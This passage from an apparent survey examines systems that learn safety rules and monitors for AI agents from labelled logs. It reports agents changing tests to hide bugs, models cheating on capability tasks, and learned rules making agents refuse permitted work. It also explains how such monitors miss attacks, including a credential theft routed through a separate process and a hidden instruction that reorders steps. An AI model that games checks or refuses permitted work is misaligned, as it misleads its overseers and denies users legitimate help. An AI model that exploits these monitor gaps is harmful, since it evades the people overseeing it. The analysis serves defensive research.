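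Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on a slippery version of FrozenLake, where the player often slides sideways. They trained ten good strategies to reach a campsite while avoiding holes, and ten bad ones only to reach the campsite. PriTL returned P>0.76[G ¬h], which means the player has a more than 76% chance of never being in a hole (h). The rule includes avoiding holes, which only the good strategies were trained to do, and leaves out the campsite, since both groups were trained to reach it.

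The effect is clearer in another test, where the task was to reach campsite a and then campsite b. The researchers compared strategies that did this reliably with strategies from earlier in training. From 10 chains, PriTL learned only that the player reaches b with high probability. From larger samples, it learned that the player reaches both a and b, each with high probability, but the rule never included the required order. A separating formula describes a difference between the good and bad examples, so it is likely to omit any requirement that both groups meet or that a shorter formula can replace.

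### Changing the label of one run

Labels based on complaints are outcome labels. Compliance labels mark whether the agent followed its procedure, and under them run 7 is also bad. The conjunction of the two intended rules, ((¬R) W V) ∧ ((¬R) W C), then separates the seven good runs from the three bad ones, but neither rule can do this alone.

The labels now agree with the company's intention in every case, but a miner that looks for the smallest formula would still not find the conjunction of the company's rules. The conjunction has size 9, and ¬XXR, which has size 4, separates the same runs. All three bad runs skipped one step, so their third event is a refund, and no good run has a refund in that position. As a guardrail, ¬XXR would block V C R N, which satisfies both of the company's rules, and allow L L L R, which breaks both.

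Restricting the search to precedence rules and their conjunctions removes this formula. "No R before C" is then the only rule that excludes runs 8 and 9 without excluding a good run. Four candidates of equal size remain for run 7: no lookup, no confirmation, no refund or no note before the identity check. We can't tell from the ten runs which is meant. If someone labelled a run such as L V C R N good, where the agent looks up the order first and checks the identity before paying, that one run would eliminate "no lookup before the check".

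### Where the labels come from

Benchmarks usually supply outcome labels, because a program can check a final answer or the final state of a database. Elkoussy and Perez measured how far such labels can diverge from compliance. They gave seven models tasks with artificial arithmetic tools and a required procedure, and generated a correct reference run for each task. Elkoussy and Perez then scored each answer as right or wrong and calculated compliance as the weighted share of the procedure's rules that the run satisfied. Three of the models show the range:

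| Model | Correct answers | Compliance | Checks passed on overall order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but seldom called its tools in the required order. A miner that learned from the model's successful runs would have to reject the required order as a rule, just as it rejects "no R before V" when run 7 counts as good. Qwen3-Next-80B would cause the opposite error, because many of its failed runs followed most of the procedure and the miner would look for a fault in steps that were mostly correct.

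Compliance labels avoid this problem, but here they came from rules that the researchers already had. An operator who has a program that checks compliance has little left to mine. Mining is useful when people can recognise a bad run but have not written down what makes it bad, so people have to read runs and mark them. Bad runs may also be scarce. Göbl gives the example of self-driving cars, where producing a bad run could mean hitting a pedestrian. An operator can let an agent make bad refunds in a simulated shop, but its mistakes there may differ from those it makes with real customers.

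Another language model could do the marking. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez had agents answer questions about code and compared two ways of deciding whether the logged tool results supported an answer. One was a rule that every name, path and number in the answer must appear in some tool result. The other was DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge, asked five times per run. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, slightly more than the 75% or so expected by chance, given that the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule 20.9%. These figures also imply that about 2.5% of the answers passed both tests, so most answers that the judge accepted failed the rule.

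Neither the rule nor the judge is a clean standard for assessing the other. The rule accepts a refusal that names nothing, because there is nothing to check, while the judge may assess claims that the rule doesn't cover. Still, a miner trained on the rule's labels would learn something quite different from one trained on the judge's.

In conventional software, suspect runs can be identified without labelling them by hand. *Mining Temporal Specifications for Error Detection* (Weimer and Necula, 2005) treats runs that go through error handling as more suspect than ordinary ones, because programmers often make mistakes in that code, such as forgetting to close a file after a failure. Agent logs also record failed tool calls and timeouts, which could serve as a rough label. But an agent that pays without asking gets no error message, so this label would miss all three violations in the refund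 log.

Whether a run counts as good can depend on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. If cheating runs count as successes, a formula that separates good runs from bad ones has to allow the cheating.

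We found no published study that learns LTL formulas from labelled runs of language-model agents, though one may exist. The experiments with Scarlet, Bolt and PriTL use artificial runs, games and protocols. The closest work is AutoSpec, which uses labelled agent runs to correct existing rules.

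## Correcting existing rules with labelled runs

Operators usually have some safety rules before they collect any labelled runs, such as a rule that blocks commands which delete a whole disk. As models, tools and prompts change, some of these rules start to block harmless work and others miss new hazards. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps the experts' rules and edits them, using agent runs that people have labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A written rule records what someone wanted, which a log can't do, and editing the rule could remove that information.

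AutoSpec, published in June 2026, builds its rules from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single event. One predicate tests whether a command deletes files, and another tests whether a household robot is close to a stove or a knife. The library has 16 to 24 predicates per domain. A rule fires on any event that meets its condition, and AutoSpec classifies a run as unsafe if any rule fires during it. Each label applies to a whole run, so a reviewer doesn't have to identify which event was unsafe.

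### Refinement from mistakes

AutoSpec follows a pattern called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One component proposes a program, another searches for an input on which the program is wrong, and that input constrains the next proposal. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) describes the process as iterative repair. Kouteili and colleagues similarly added each new FrozenLake failure to the bad runs and mined again.

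In the standard form, the second component checks the program against a specification on all inputs. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) places this in a wider family of methods in which a learner repeatedly queries an oracle. AutoSpec has no specification, so it checks against the labelled runs instead. A rule set that passes this check may still be wrong about other runs.

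Each round has four steps:

1. AutoSpec replays the labelled runs and collects the mistakes. A false alarm is a safe run that the rules flag, and a miss is an unsafe run that they don't.
2. It looks for predicates that distinguish the misses from the false alarms.
3. It uses these predicates to build edited versions of the rules.
4. It scores every edited version on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

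The main score is again F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag).

Step 2 uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples. Given background facts B and positive and negative examples, it searches for a hypothesis H such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one. In AutoSpec, the facts record which predicates are true at each event, the misses are the positive examples, and the false alarms are the negative ones. The ILASP solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that covers every miss and no false alarm. This resembles the search for a separating formula, but it uses no temporal operators and covers only the runs that the current rules get wrong.

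The solver only names useful predicates. AutoSpec then applies them through four edits, where φ is the rule's current condition and p is a predicate:

| Edit | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | φ becomes φ ∧ p | Fewer false alarms |
| Add an exception | φ becomes φ ∧ ¬p | Fewer false alarms |
| Add a branch | A new rule joins the set | Fewer misses |
| Drop a condition | φ ∧ p becomes φ | Fewer misses |

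Fixing a miss can create new false alarms, so AutoSpec also tries several edits at once. When Ma and colleagues allowed only single edits, the final F1 on their code runs fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs and a rule that flags every network call, net_call(e). In the first round, the rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. The predicate is_pkg_mgr identifies these scripts, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception, which raises precision to 0.75.

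In the second round, AutoSpec finds a miss. A script stole credentials and reached the network through a separate process, so net_call was never true. The solver names two predicates, rd_cred (the agent reads credentials) and ext_host (it contacts an outside machine), and AutoSpec adds them as a branch. The final rule flags an event e if

(net_call(e) ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr(e)) ∨ (rd_cred(e) ∧ ext_host(e)).

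The exception covers every package-manager call, including one that installs malicious software. No run in the example made such a call, so the exception does not lower the score. A person who reads the rule could notice the gap and narrow the exception.

Some details of the example are inconsistent. The description of the second round lists two false alarms, both from package-manager scripts that the first round had already exempted. More seriously, Ma and colleagues say that rd_cred and ext_host hold "at different steps" of the missed run, but a rule tests one event at a time. If the script read the credentials in one step and sent them in the next, the new branch would not fire on either step. Catching this run requires a temporal formula such as F(rd_cred ∧ F ext_host), "the agent reads credentials and contacts an outside machine then or later". Ma and colleagues themselves mention this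 sequence as an example of two harmless actions that are dangerous together.

### How accurate the edited rules are

The researchers tested AutoSpec on 291 runs. Agents that execute Python code produced 191 of the runs, of which 91 were unsafe. Simulated household robots produced the other 100, of which 52 were unsafe. The expert rules came from AgentSpec, an existing rule system for agents. The language-model classifier in the table received five examples of each label.

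| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms / misses | Robot: F1 | Robot: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec without inductive logic programming | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The expert rules flagged too much code and missed most of the robots' unsafe runs. AutoSpec corrected both faults, but it did much worse when simple coverage statistics replaced its logic solver.

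The reported figures cast doubt on whether these scores come from runs that AutoSpec did not use for editing, as the protocol specifies. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe robot runs and had a recall of 0.327, so the test included 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe robot run in the dataset. The other robot rows give the same number. In the code half of the table, AutoSpec's row implies 48 unsafe runs and the other rows imply 38, so the rows don't describe the same test set. AutoSpec's two F1 scores also equal the scores that Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the runs used in editing.

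A separate experiment gives more reliable figures because the researchers edited the rules on a random 70% of the runs and tested them on the remaining 30%, which stood for incoming tasks. F1 on the incoming tasks was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot score is still far above the expert rules' 0.493 but below the language-model classifier's 0.881, although the two come from different sets of runs. There were 30 incoming robot runs, so the precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 most likely mean that the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged four of 12 safe ones, a false-alarm rate that would be disruptive in a household robot.

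The code score has a different weakness, because a language model generated the safe runs, while the unsafe ones came from RedCode, an existing benchmark. The model was told to produce harmless operations that resemble the unsafe categories "but avoid triggering security predicates". AutoSpec's rules consist of such predicates, so the prompts may have made the two groups easier to separate than in real use. The expert rules still raised 31 false alarms, so the separation was not trivial, but a test on safe runs from ordinary work would be more convincing.

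### What single-event rules can express

The code runs average 1.4 events. Every run has at least one event, so at least 60% have exactly one and therefore no order to learn. The robot runs average 5.1 events, but each rule still applies to one event at a time. Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work and point out that a predicate can already include history.

In the refund log example, suppose the company starts with one expert rule, which flags a refund if no identity check came earlier, and labels each run by whether it followed procedure. The rule catches run 7 but misses runs 8 and 9, so its F1 is 0.50. Adding a branch that flags every refund raises F1 to only 0.55, because it catches both missed runs but also flags five proper ones. Adding the exception "the customer has already confirmed" to this branch removes the five false alarms and raises F1 to 1. The original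 rule and the new branch together flag exactly the runs that break (¬R) W V or (¬R) W C.

AutoSpec could therefore find both intended rules without a temporal operator, and its small library of predicates excludes accidental rules such as "the third event is not a refund". But the library must already contain the predicate "the customer has already confirmed". Whoever writes that predicate already knows most of the rule, which is that an earlier confirmation matters.

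The same procedure can damage a correct rule if the labels record complaints instead. Run 7 then counts as safe, so the identity rule's only alarm is false. An exception for customers who have confirmed removes that alarm, and the branch for unconfirmed refunds catches runs 8 and 9, so F1 is again 1. But the edited rule lets the agent refund anyone who confirms, without checking their identity. Someone should therefore compare each edited rule with the original before using it. Ten practitioners in the AutoSpec study found its rules easy to read, which should help with this comparison.

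Inductive logic programming is compatible with temporal operators. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting computer intrusions, lists LTLf learning among the uses of inductive logic programming, and *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) lists event detection and automata learning among the uses of ILASP, AutoSpec's solver. ILASP can also tolerate wrong labels. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains that each example may have a weight, which ILASP counts as a penalty if the hypothesis gets that example wrong.

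Outside work on language models, researchers already repair rules that have temporal operators. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) work with specifications that separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. In their example, an arbiter decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, written G a, and guarantees that it grants no access while inactive. A run in which something switches the arbiter off violates the assumption.

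An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues repaired this specification by dropping the assumption and the guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the assumption to G F a, meaning that the arbiter always becomes active again, and keep every guarantee. They attribute the earlier result partly to stopping at the first repair that worked and partly to a search space that lacked such weaker temporal patterns. An editor of agent rules could make the same mistake by dropping a requirement when a small exception would be enough. G F a would need adjusting for a logged session, because on a finite run it requires only that the arbiter is active at the end.

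### Conditional rules from failed coding runs

AutoSpec needs both safe and unsafe runs, but *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, September 2026) learns from failures alone. It starts from 642 failed runs of coding agents on 382 tasks. Reviewers had identified the abnormal action in each run. Each task combines ordinary work on a code repository with one planted difficulty, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

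For each failure, AgentGuard records the context, what the agent did, what resulted, the evidence and the stage of work. It converts this record into a rule with five fields. If an agent changed a test to hide a bug instead of fixing the bug, for example, the rule would be:

- **When:** the task asks for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- **DoNot:** change the test to get around the failure.
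- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **ApplyAt:** while changing the project and checking the result.

AgentGuard then removes duplicate rules and merges a narrow rule into a broader one if this forbids no additional legitimate work. Rules that require different responses stay separate. This process turned 461 failures on 282 tasks into 15 rules. When the agent receives an instruction, it first picks the relevant group of rules from five, then loads only the rules it needs into its prompt. The rules are advice to the model, and no software blocks an action that breaks them.

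Dai and Wang tested the rules on the other 100 tasks. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 three times per task without the rules and three times with them, 600 runs in all.

| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted difficulty handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
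| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Successful in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules prevented many failures but also made the agent give up on work that it could have done safely. The drop in completed work from 49% to 42% could be chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −17 to +3 percentage points. The rise in refusals is too large to be chance. Learning only from failures probably contributes to this rise, because failures show where a rule should apply but not where it blocks safe work. AutoSpec uses safe runs to find such cases.

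Three reviewers judged every run, and they agreed closely before discussing their differences. But the added instructions were visible in the logs, so the reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments. All the runs used one model and one repository. The experiment had no third group with handwritten rules or a general reminder to be careful, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the rules from failures.

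Several of the 15 rules concern order. One requires the agent to diagnose a failed command before retrying it, and another requires it to validate its work before claiming to have finished. Dai and Wang state these rules in English, which leaves the model to decide whether the second rule requires a new validation after each edit. A translation into logic has to specify this. The formula (¬claim) W validate, "no claim before validation", accepts a run in which the agent validates its work, edits the code again and then claims success. To require a new validation after each edit, the rule would have to be written as G(edit → ((¬claim) W validate)).

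### Proposed edits, conflict checks and evidence

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model to propose edits to rules and ordinary software to decide which edits take effect. It starts with no rules and revises its own as feedback arrives. A language model first converts each run into one structured event with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field has a fixed vocabulary. A rule lists conditions on these fields and a decision, either "allow" or "refuse".

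After each batch of labelled runs, VEPA gives a stronger model examples that the current rules get wrong and others that they get right. The model proposes adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules, and VEPA evaluates up to 30 proposals per update. A checker rejects any proposal that contains an invalid rule or a conflict, meaning two rules with opposite decisions that could both apply to the same event.

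Suppose one rule refuses a refund if the agent has not checked the customer's identity, and another allows a refund if the customer has confirmed it. A refund like the one in run 7, with a confirmation and no identity check, matches both. The checker would reject this pair and return the clashing event to the model, which could then add "and the identity check succeeded" to the second rule. The checker checks every event that the vocabulary can describe, so it would find this conflict even without run 7. But it can't determine which rule the company wants to keep.

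VEPA is less strict about regressions, which are previously correct decisions that an edit makes wrong. It scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on repairing failures and on preserving correct decisions, then picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. A candidate with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore beats one with 0.6 and 1.0, even though only the second preserves every correct decision. In the experiments, VEPA's edits made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the four other learning methods.

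A rule that passes these checks has no effect until enough labelled cases support it. If s cases agree with the rule and c cases contradict it, VEPA models the rule's error rate with the distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + s), and activates the rule when the median is at most 5%. Without contradictions, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)), so the rule needs 13 supporting cases. With one contradiction it needs about 32, and with two about 51. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule.

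This threshold gives only a weak guarantee. After 13 supporting cases, the estimated chance that the true error rate is above 5% is still 49%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 cases, close to the 59 clean runs calculated earlier for the same limit. The cases may also include the ones that led the model to propose the rule, which makes the rule look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose a low threshold so that the set of active rules would grow quickly.

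For rare or costly violations, though, even 13 cases are a lot. A rule that refuses unconfirmed refunds gains support only from unconfirmed refunds that someone has labelled as wrong. The refund log has two such refunds in ten sessions, so collecting 13 would take about 65 sessions, or 130 if people label only half of them. A company that already knows it wants this rule is better off writing it by hand.

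Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded agent runs from three benchmarks, and normally revealed the labels of half the runs in each batch. On a mixed stream from all three benchmarks, VEPA's F1, averaged over allowing and refusing, was about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail, which both store their lessons in English. All the systems were scored only on events for which VEPA had an active rule. This favours VEPA, because it can abstain when it lacks evidence. When a language model decided the remaining events, the combined system still scored highest over the whole stream.

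The researchers also corrupted the feedback by reversing each revealed label with 10% probability. VEPA's F1 fell to about 0.81, while AGrail scored 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. In another test, they corrupted labels only among prompt-injection cases, in which the agent reads text containing hostile instructions. VEPA scored 0.83 and the best alternative 0.81. VEPA still scored highest in both tests, but random errors lowered its F1 by about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for AGrail.

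Random errors also interfere with the evidence threshold. If 10% of labels are wrong, the labels will contradict even a perfect rule in about 10% of its cases. That is twice the permitted error rate, so the rule should become inactive once enough cases accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many events the active rules covered in this test, and F1 on covered events would not reveal a loss of coverage.

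Removing VEPA's checker lowered F1 over the whole stream by 0.13, the largest drop from removing any single component. Removing the evidence threshold lowered it by 0.03. This comparison counted abstentions as errors, so the 0.03 already includes the penalty for decisions the threshold delayed.

VEPA's rules can't directly constrain the order of steps, because each run is reduced to a single event before any rule applies. A field can record that the customer gave authorisation, but the rules can't check whether this happened before or after the payment. If the language model fills in the fields without reflecting that order, a run in which the agent paid first and asked afterward looks the same as one in which it asked first. Nguyen and colleagues list temporal rules as future work.

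## Enforcing normal behaviour as the policy

AutoSpec, AgentGuard and VEPA all learn from someone's judgement that a particular run was bad. Some security systems don't use such judgements. They record an agent while it works normally, then block or flag anything that does not resemble the recording, which in effect makes the agent's usual behaviour the policy.

### Normal, permitted and safe

Behaviour is normal if the agent usually does it, permitted if the rules of the people responsible allow it, and safe if it causes no harm. A log is direct evidence only of what is normal. In the refund example, these three properties come apart in several ways:

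- Paying without the customer's confirmation is fairly normal, since it happened in two of eight refunds, but the company forbids it.
- Looking up the order before checking the customer's identity (L V C R N) is permitted, but it never happened.
- The refund in run 7 broke the rules, but it did no harm if the customer was the real account holder.
- A refund to a thief who knows the customer's details, passes the check and confirms is permitted but unsafe.

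Access control, which determines who may use which data and functions in a computer system, has a similar distinction. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) separates an organisation's security policy from the machine-readable policy that its software enforces. In one example, employees should have only their own department's permissions, but the software mistakenly gives Bob one from another department. If Bob uses it, the software records the request as authorised, even though it breaks the organisation's policy. A miner that learned from this log would treat Bob's extra permission as correct.

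### AgentGuardian

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, present a system, published in January 2026 and unrelated to AgentGuard, that learns an agent's limits during a trial period called staging. Users give the agent ordinary tasks, and the system then works in four steps:

1. It builds a control-flow graph from the sequences of tool calls. Like a directly-follows automaton, the graph lets one tool follow another only if this happened in a staging run. The policy also lists which earlier calls may lead up to each tool.
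2. It converts each call into 150 numbers that represent the tool, its input and result, the model's stated reasoning, and measurements such as the time of day. It then groups similar calls into clusters.
3. It writes a rule for each cluster. Numbers must stay within limits taken from the staging runs, and text must match a pattern built from shared beginnings and endings. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges the draft patterns into a shorter set.
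4. During later use, it allows a call only if the graph permits the step and at least one cluster's rule accepts the input. Otherwise it raises an alert and tells the model to interrupt its work. In critical cases it can end the run.

The policy for one research agent's file-reading tool allows the agent to read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33, the earliest and latest times in the staging runs. Abaev and colleagues describe this as enforcing normal working hours, but the runs are no evidence that anyone objects to evening work. The rule for file names, by contrast, is too permissive. It is meant to restrict the agent to text files in two folders, but the pattern as printed has a third alternative that matches any text file whose path contains no spaces.

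The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two agents that ran on GPT-4.1. They generated 100 benign requests for each agent and used 60 for staging and 40 for testing. They also added ten misleading requests per agent to the test.

| Agent | Misleading requests missed | Benign requests wrongly blocked | Benign requests that failed through a model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
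| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The system therefore missed 10% of the misleading requests and wrongly blocked 10% of the benign ones. In the cases in the last column, the model had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool, and AgentGuardian flagged the mistake. Abaev and colleagues reasonably don't count these as false alarms, but altogether 14 of 80 legitimate requests failed. With two misses in 20 misleading requests, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Some of the misleading requests were also easy to catch, such as one with two @ signs in an email address.

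The staging runs were benign because the researchers had generated the requests themselves. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading would happen during staging in a company either. They suggest removing rare or abnormal inputs with a frequency threshold or having IT staff review them. These precautions would not catch a bad habit, because a habit is common in the log and looks normal.

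### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, October 2025) gives more weight to the content of the calls. The system reads the calls and responses between an agent and its tools, so it does not need the model's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents advises patients which hospital department to visit. It looks up symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. TraceAegis learns from such runs as follows:

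1. It assigns each tool a level in a hierarchy. Keywords come first, recommendations second, and the departments share the third level because their order varies.
2. It splits each run into execution units, which contain one tool from each level. The example gives one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
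4. The model merges rules that use the same sequence of tools. Another run about arm pain would extend the rule to "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis checks a new run by splitting it into units in the same way. If a unit has never occurred before, TraceAegis flags the run. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the unit's details meet the conditions of the learned rule. A run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check.

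Splitting runs into units can lose an order that matters. Suppose TraceAegis learned only from the seven refund runs that follow procedure, with the customer's confirmation logged as a tool call. In runs 5 and 10 a note comes directly after the lookup, which puts the note, the refund and the confirmation on the same level. The units are then V L C, V L R and V L N. The structural check accepts the improper run V L R N, because it splits into V L R and V L N, which both occurred in good runs. The content check doesn't require the confirmation either, because C belongs to a different unit. The system would still flag run 7, because every unit it learned includes the identity check.

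Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and an agent that handles purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 benign runs from ordinary tasks, and 300 abnormal ones by altering the tasks or the tools' responses. The researchers thus decided which runs were benign by how they made them. They report precision and accuracy rather than false-alarm rates, but their figures imply 300 benign runs in each test and the following counts:

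| Language model used by TraceAegis | Hospital: anomalies caught | Hospital: false alarms | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 289 of 300 | 10 of 300 | 280 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 291 of 300 | 23 of 300 | 280 of 300 | 18 of 300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 280 of 300 | 108 of 300 | 214 of 300 | 65 of 300 |

The false-alarm rate ranges from 3% to 36%, depending on the model and the task. Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 caught 233 of the 300 hospital anomalies, so the learned rules improved its detection.

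Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. An internal team attacked the agent, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the runtime check that the report depended on. Neither step was suspicious by itself, so a filter that reads one message at a time would probably have missed the attack. The researchers give no false-alarm count for this trial.

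### A mined model with a written norm

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, first posted in August 2025) also learns from runs, but takes its definition of unsafe behaviour from written rules. Experts choose yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones. ProbGuard counts how often the runs moved from one state to another and builds a Markov chain from these counts. While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

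The refund log can serve as a small example. The states record whether the agent has checked the identity and whether the customer has confirmed, and the company marks any refund that lacks either as improper. The ten runs give these transitions:

| Current state | Next state, with count |
|---|---|
| S: neither | identity checked (9), unchanged (1), confirmed (1) |
| I: identity checked only | unchanged (9), both (5), improper refund (2), end without refund (2) |
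| K: confirmed only | improper refund (1) |
| B: both | proper refund (5) |

Let u be the probability of an improper refund at some later point. It is 1 in state K and 0 in state B. For the other two states,

u_I = (9/18)·u_I + 2/18, so u_I = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

u_S = (9/11)·u_I + (1/11)·u_S + (1/11)·u_K, so u_S = 0.30.

The second result matches the log, in which three of ten runs contain an improper refund, so the probability of staying proper is 0.70 at the start and 0.78 after the identity check. With θ = 0.5, the software would intervene in run 7 after the customer confirmed and before the agent paid. It would not intervene in runs 8 and 9. With a threshold above 0.78, it would intervene in those runs too, but also at the start of every session.

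A guardrail could avoid this problem by blocking the improper refund when the agent tries to make it. Prediction is more useful when harm can no longer be prevented at the last step, as with a car about to crash.

The value for state K comes from a single run. To avoid treating unseen steps as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. With n_ij observed moves from state i to state j, n_i moves from i in total, and k_i possible next states, the probability is

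P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

If the only other possible step from K is an identity check, the probability that an improper refund comes next is 2/3 rather than 1.

AgentGuardian and ProbGuard use bad runs, such as runs 8 and 9, differently. If these runs were part of AgentGuardian's staging phase, its graph would allow a refund to follow a lookup without confirmation. In ProbGuard, they raise the estimated risk after an identity check from 0 to 0.22. Unrepresentative runs can make ProbGuard's warnings come too early or too late, but they don't change what it counts as unsafe.

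Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs and took the unsafe states from an existing safety benchmark.

| Response to a predicted risk | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
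| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved far more of the useful work, but their effect depends on how the model responds to them.

The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system, which does not use a language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before they happened. Its earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

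Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. To estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household tasks would need at least 530 runs under the researchers' method. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the current state containing everything relevant to the risk. If the experts left out how long the robot had been away from the stove, more runs would not correct the estimate.

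### Rare actions, bad routines and new models

A system that permits only previously observed actions will block rare legitimate ones. If an action belongs to 2% of sessions, 60 staging runs have a 30% chance of missing it. Four of AgentGuardian's eight false blocks came from steps that departed from the learned workflows, and Abaev and colleagues conclude that they need a broader sample. The other four had unusually long inputs or processing times.

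Later logs may not correct this error, because the agent can no longer complete the blocked action. AgentGuardian's policies can be updated, but someone must first decide which blocked attempts were legitimate. The operator could also require a minimum number of approved cases before permitting a new action, as VEPA does before it activates a rule.

The policy can also make the opposite error and permit an unsafe routine because it appeared in the training runs. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove them, so a bad sequence that enters the training data stays acceptable however many good runs follow. To remove it, an operator would have to find the bad runs, delete them and train again.

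Similar errors occur in access-control data when employees change jobs and keep their old permissions. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013) describes a way to detect these permissions. They seldom fit a general rule about an employee's current job, so the miner reports the permissions that only low-quality rules can explain. This works because the errors are irregular. If an agent often skips a confirmation, the miner would find a simple, well-supported rule for the omission and would not report it as an error.

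A new model or tool also changes what is normal. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the number of benign requests that failed through model errors rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT support. They also found that policies learned from smaller models were worse, because the training runs included the models' planning errors. After a change of model, the operator has to choose between enforcing the old model's behaviour and learning a new policy from runs that include the new model's mistakes. A new tool is more disruptive, because it appears in no earlier run and the system will reject every call to it.

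### Over-permissive rules in access control

Researchers in access control have long had to decide how far a mined policy should go beyond its log. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) mine rules about attributes, such as "employees in the support department may read orders". They point out that a log gives only a lower bound on what people may do, because employees don't use every permission during the period it covers, so the policy must also grant some permissions that are not in the log, "but not too many".

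Their miner looks for a policy π with a low score on the log L:

score(π, L) = size(π) + w_o · (unseen permissions that π grants) / (number of users) + w_u · (share of log entries that π forbids).

The weight w_o penalizes granting unseen permissions, while w_u penalizes forbidding logged uses. With a moderate w_u, the miner can leave out a few log entries that may be violations.

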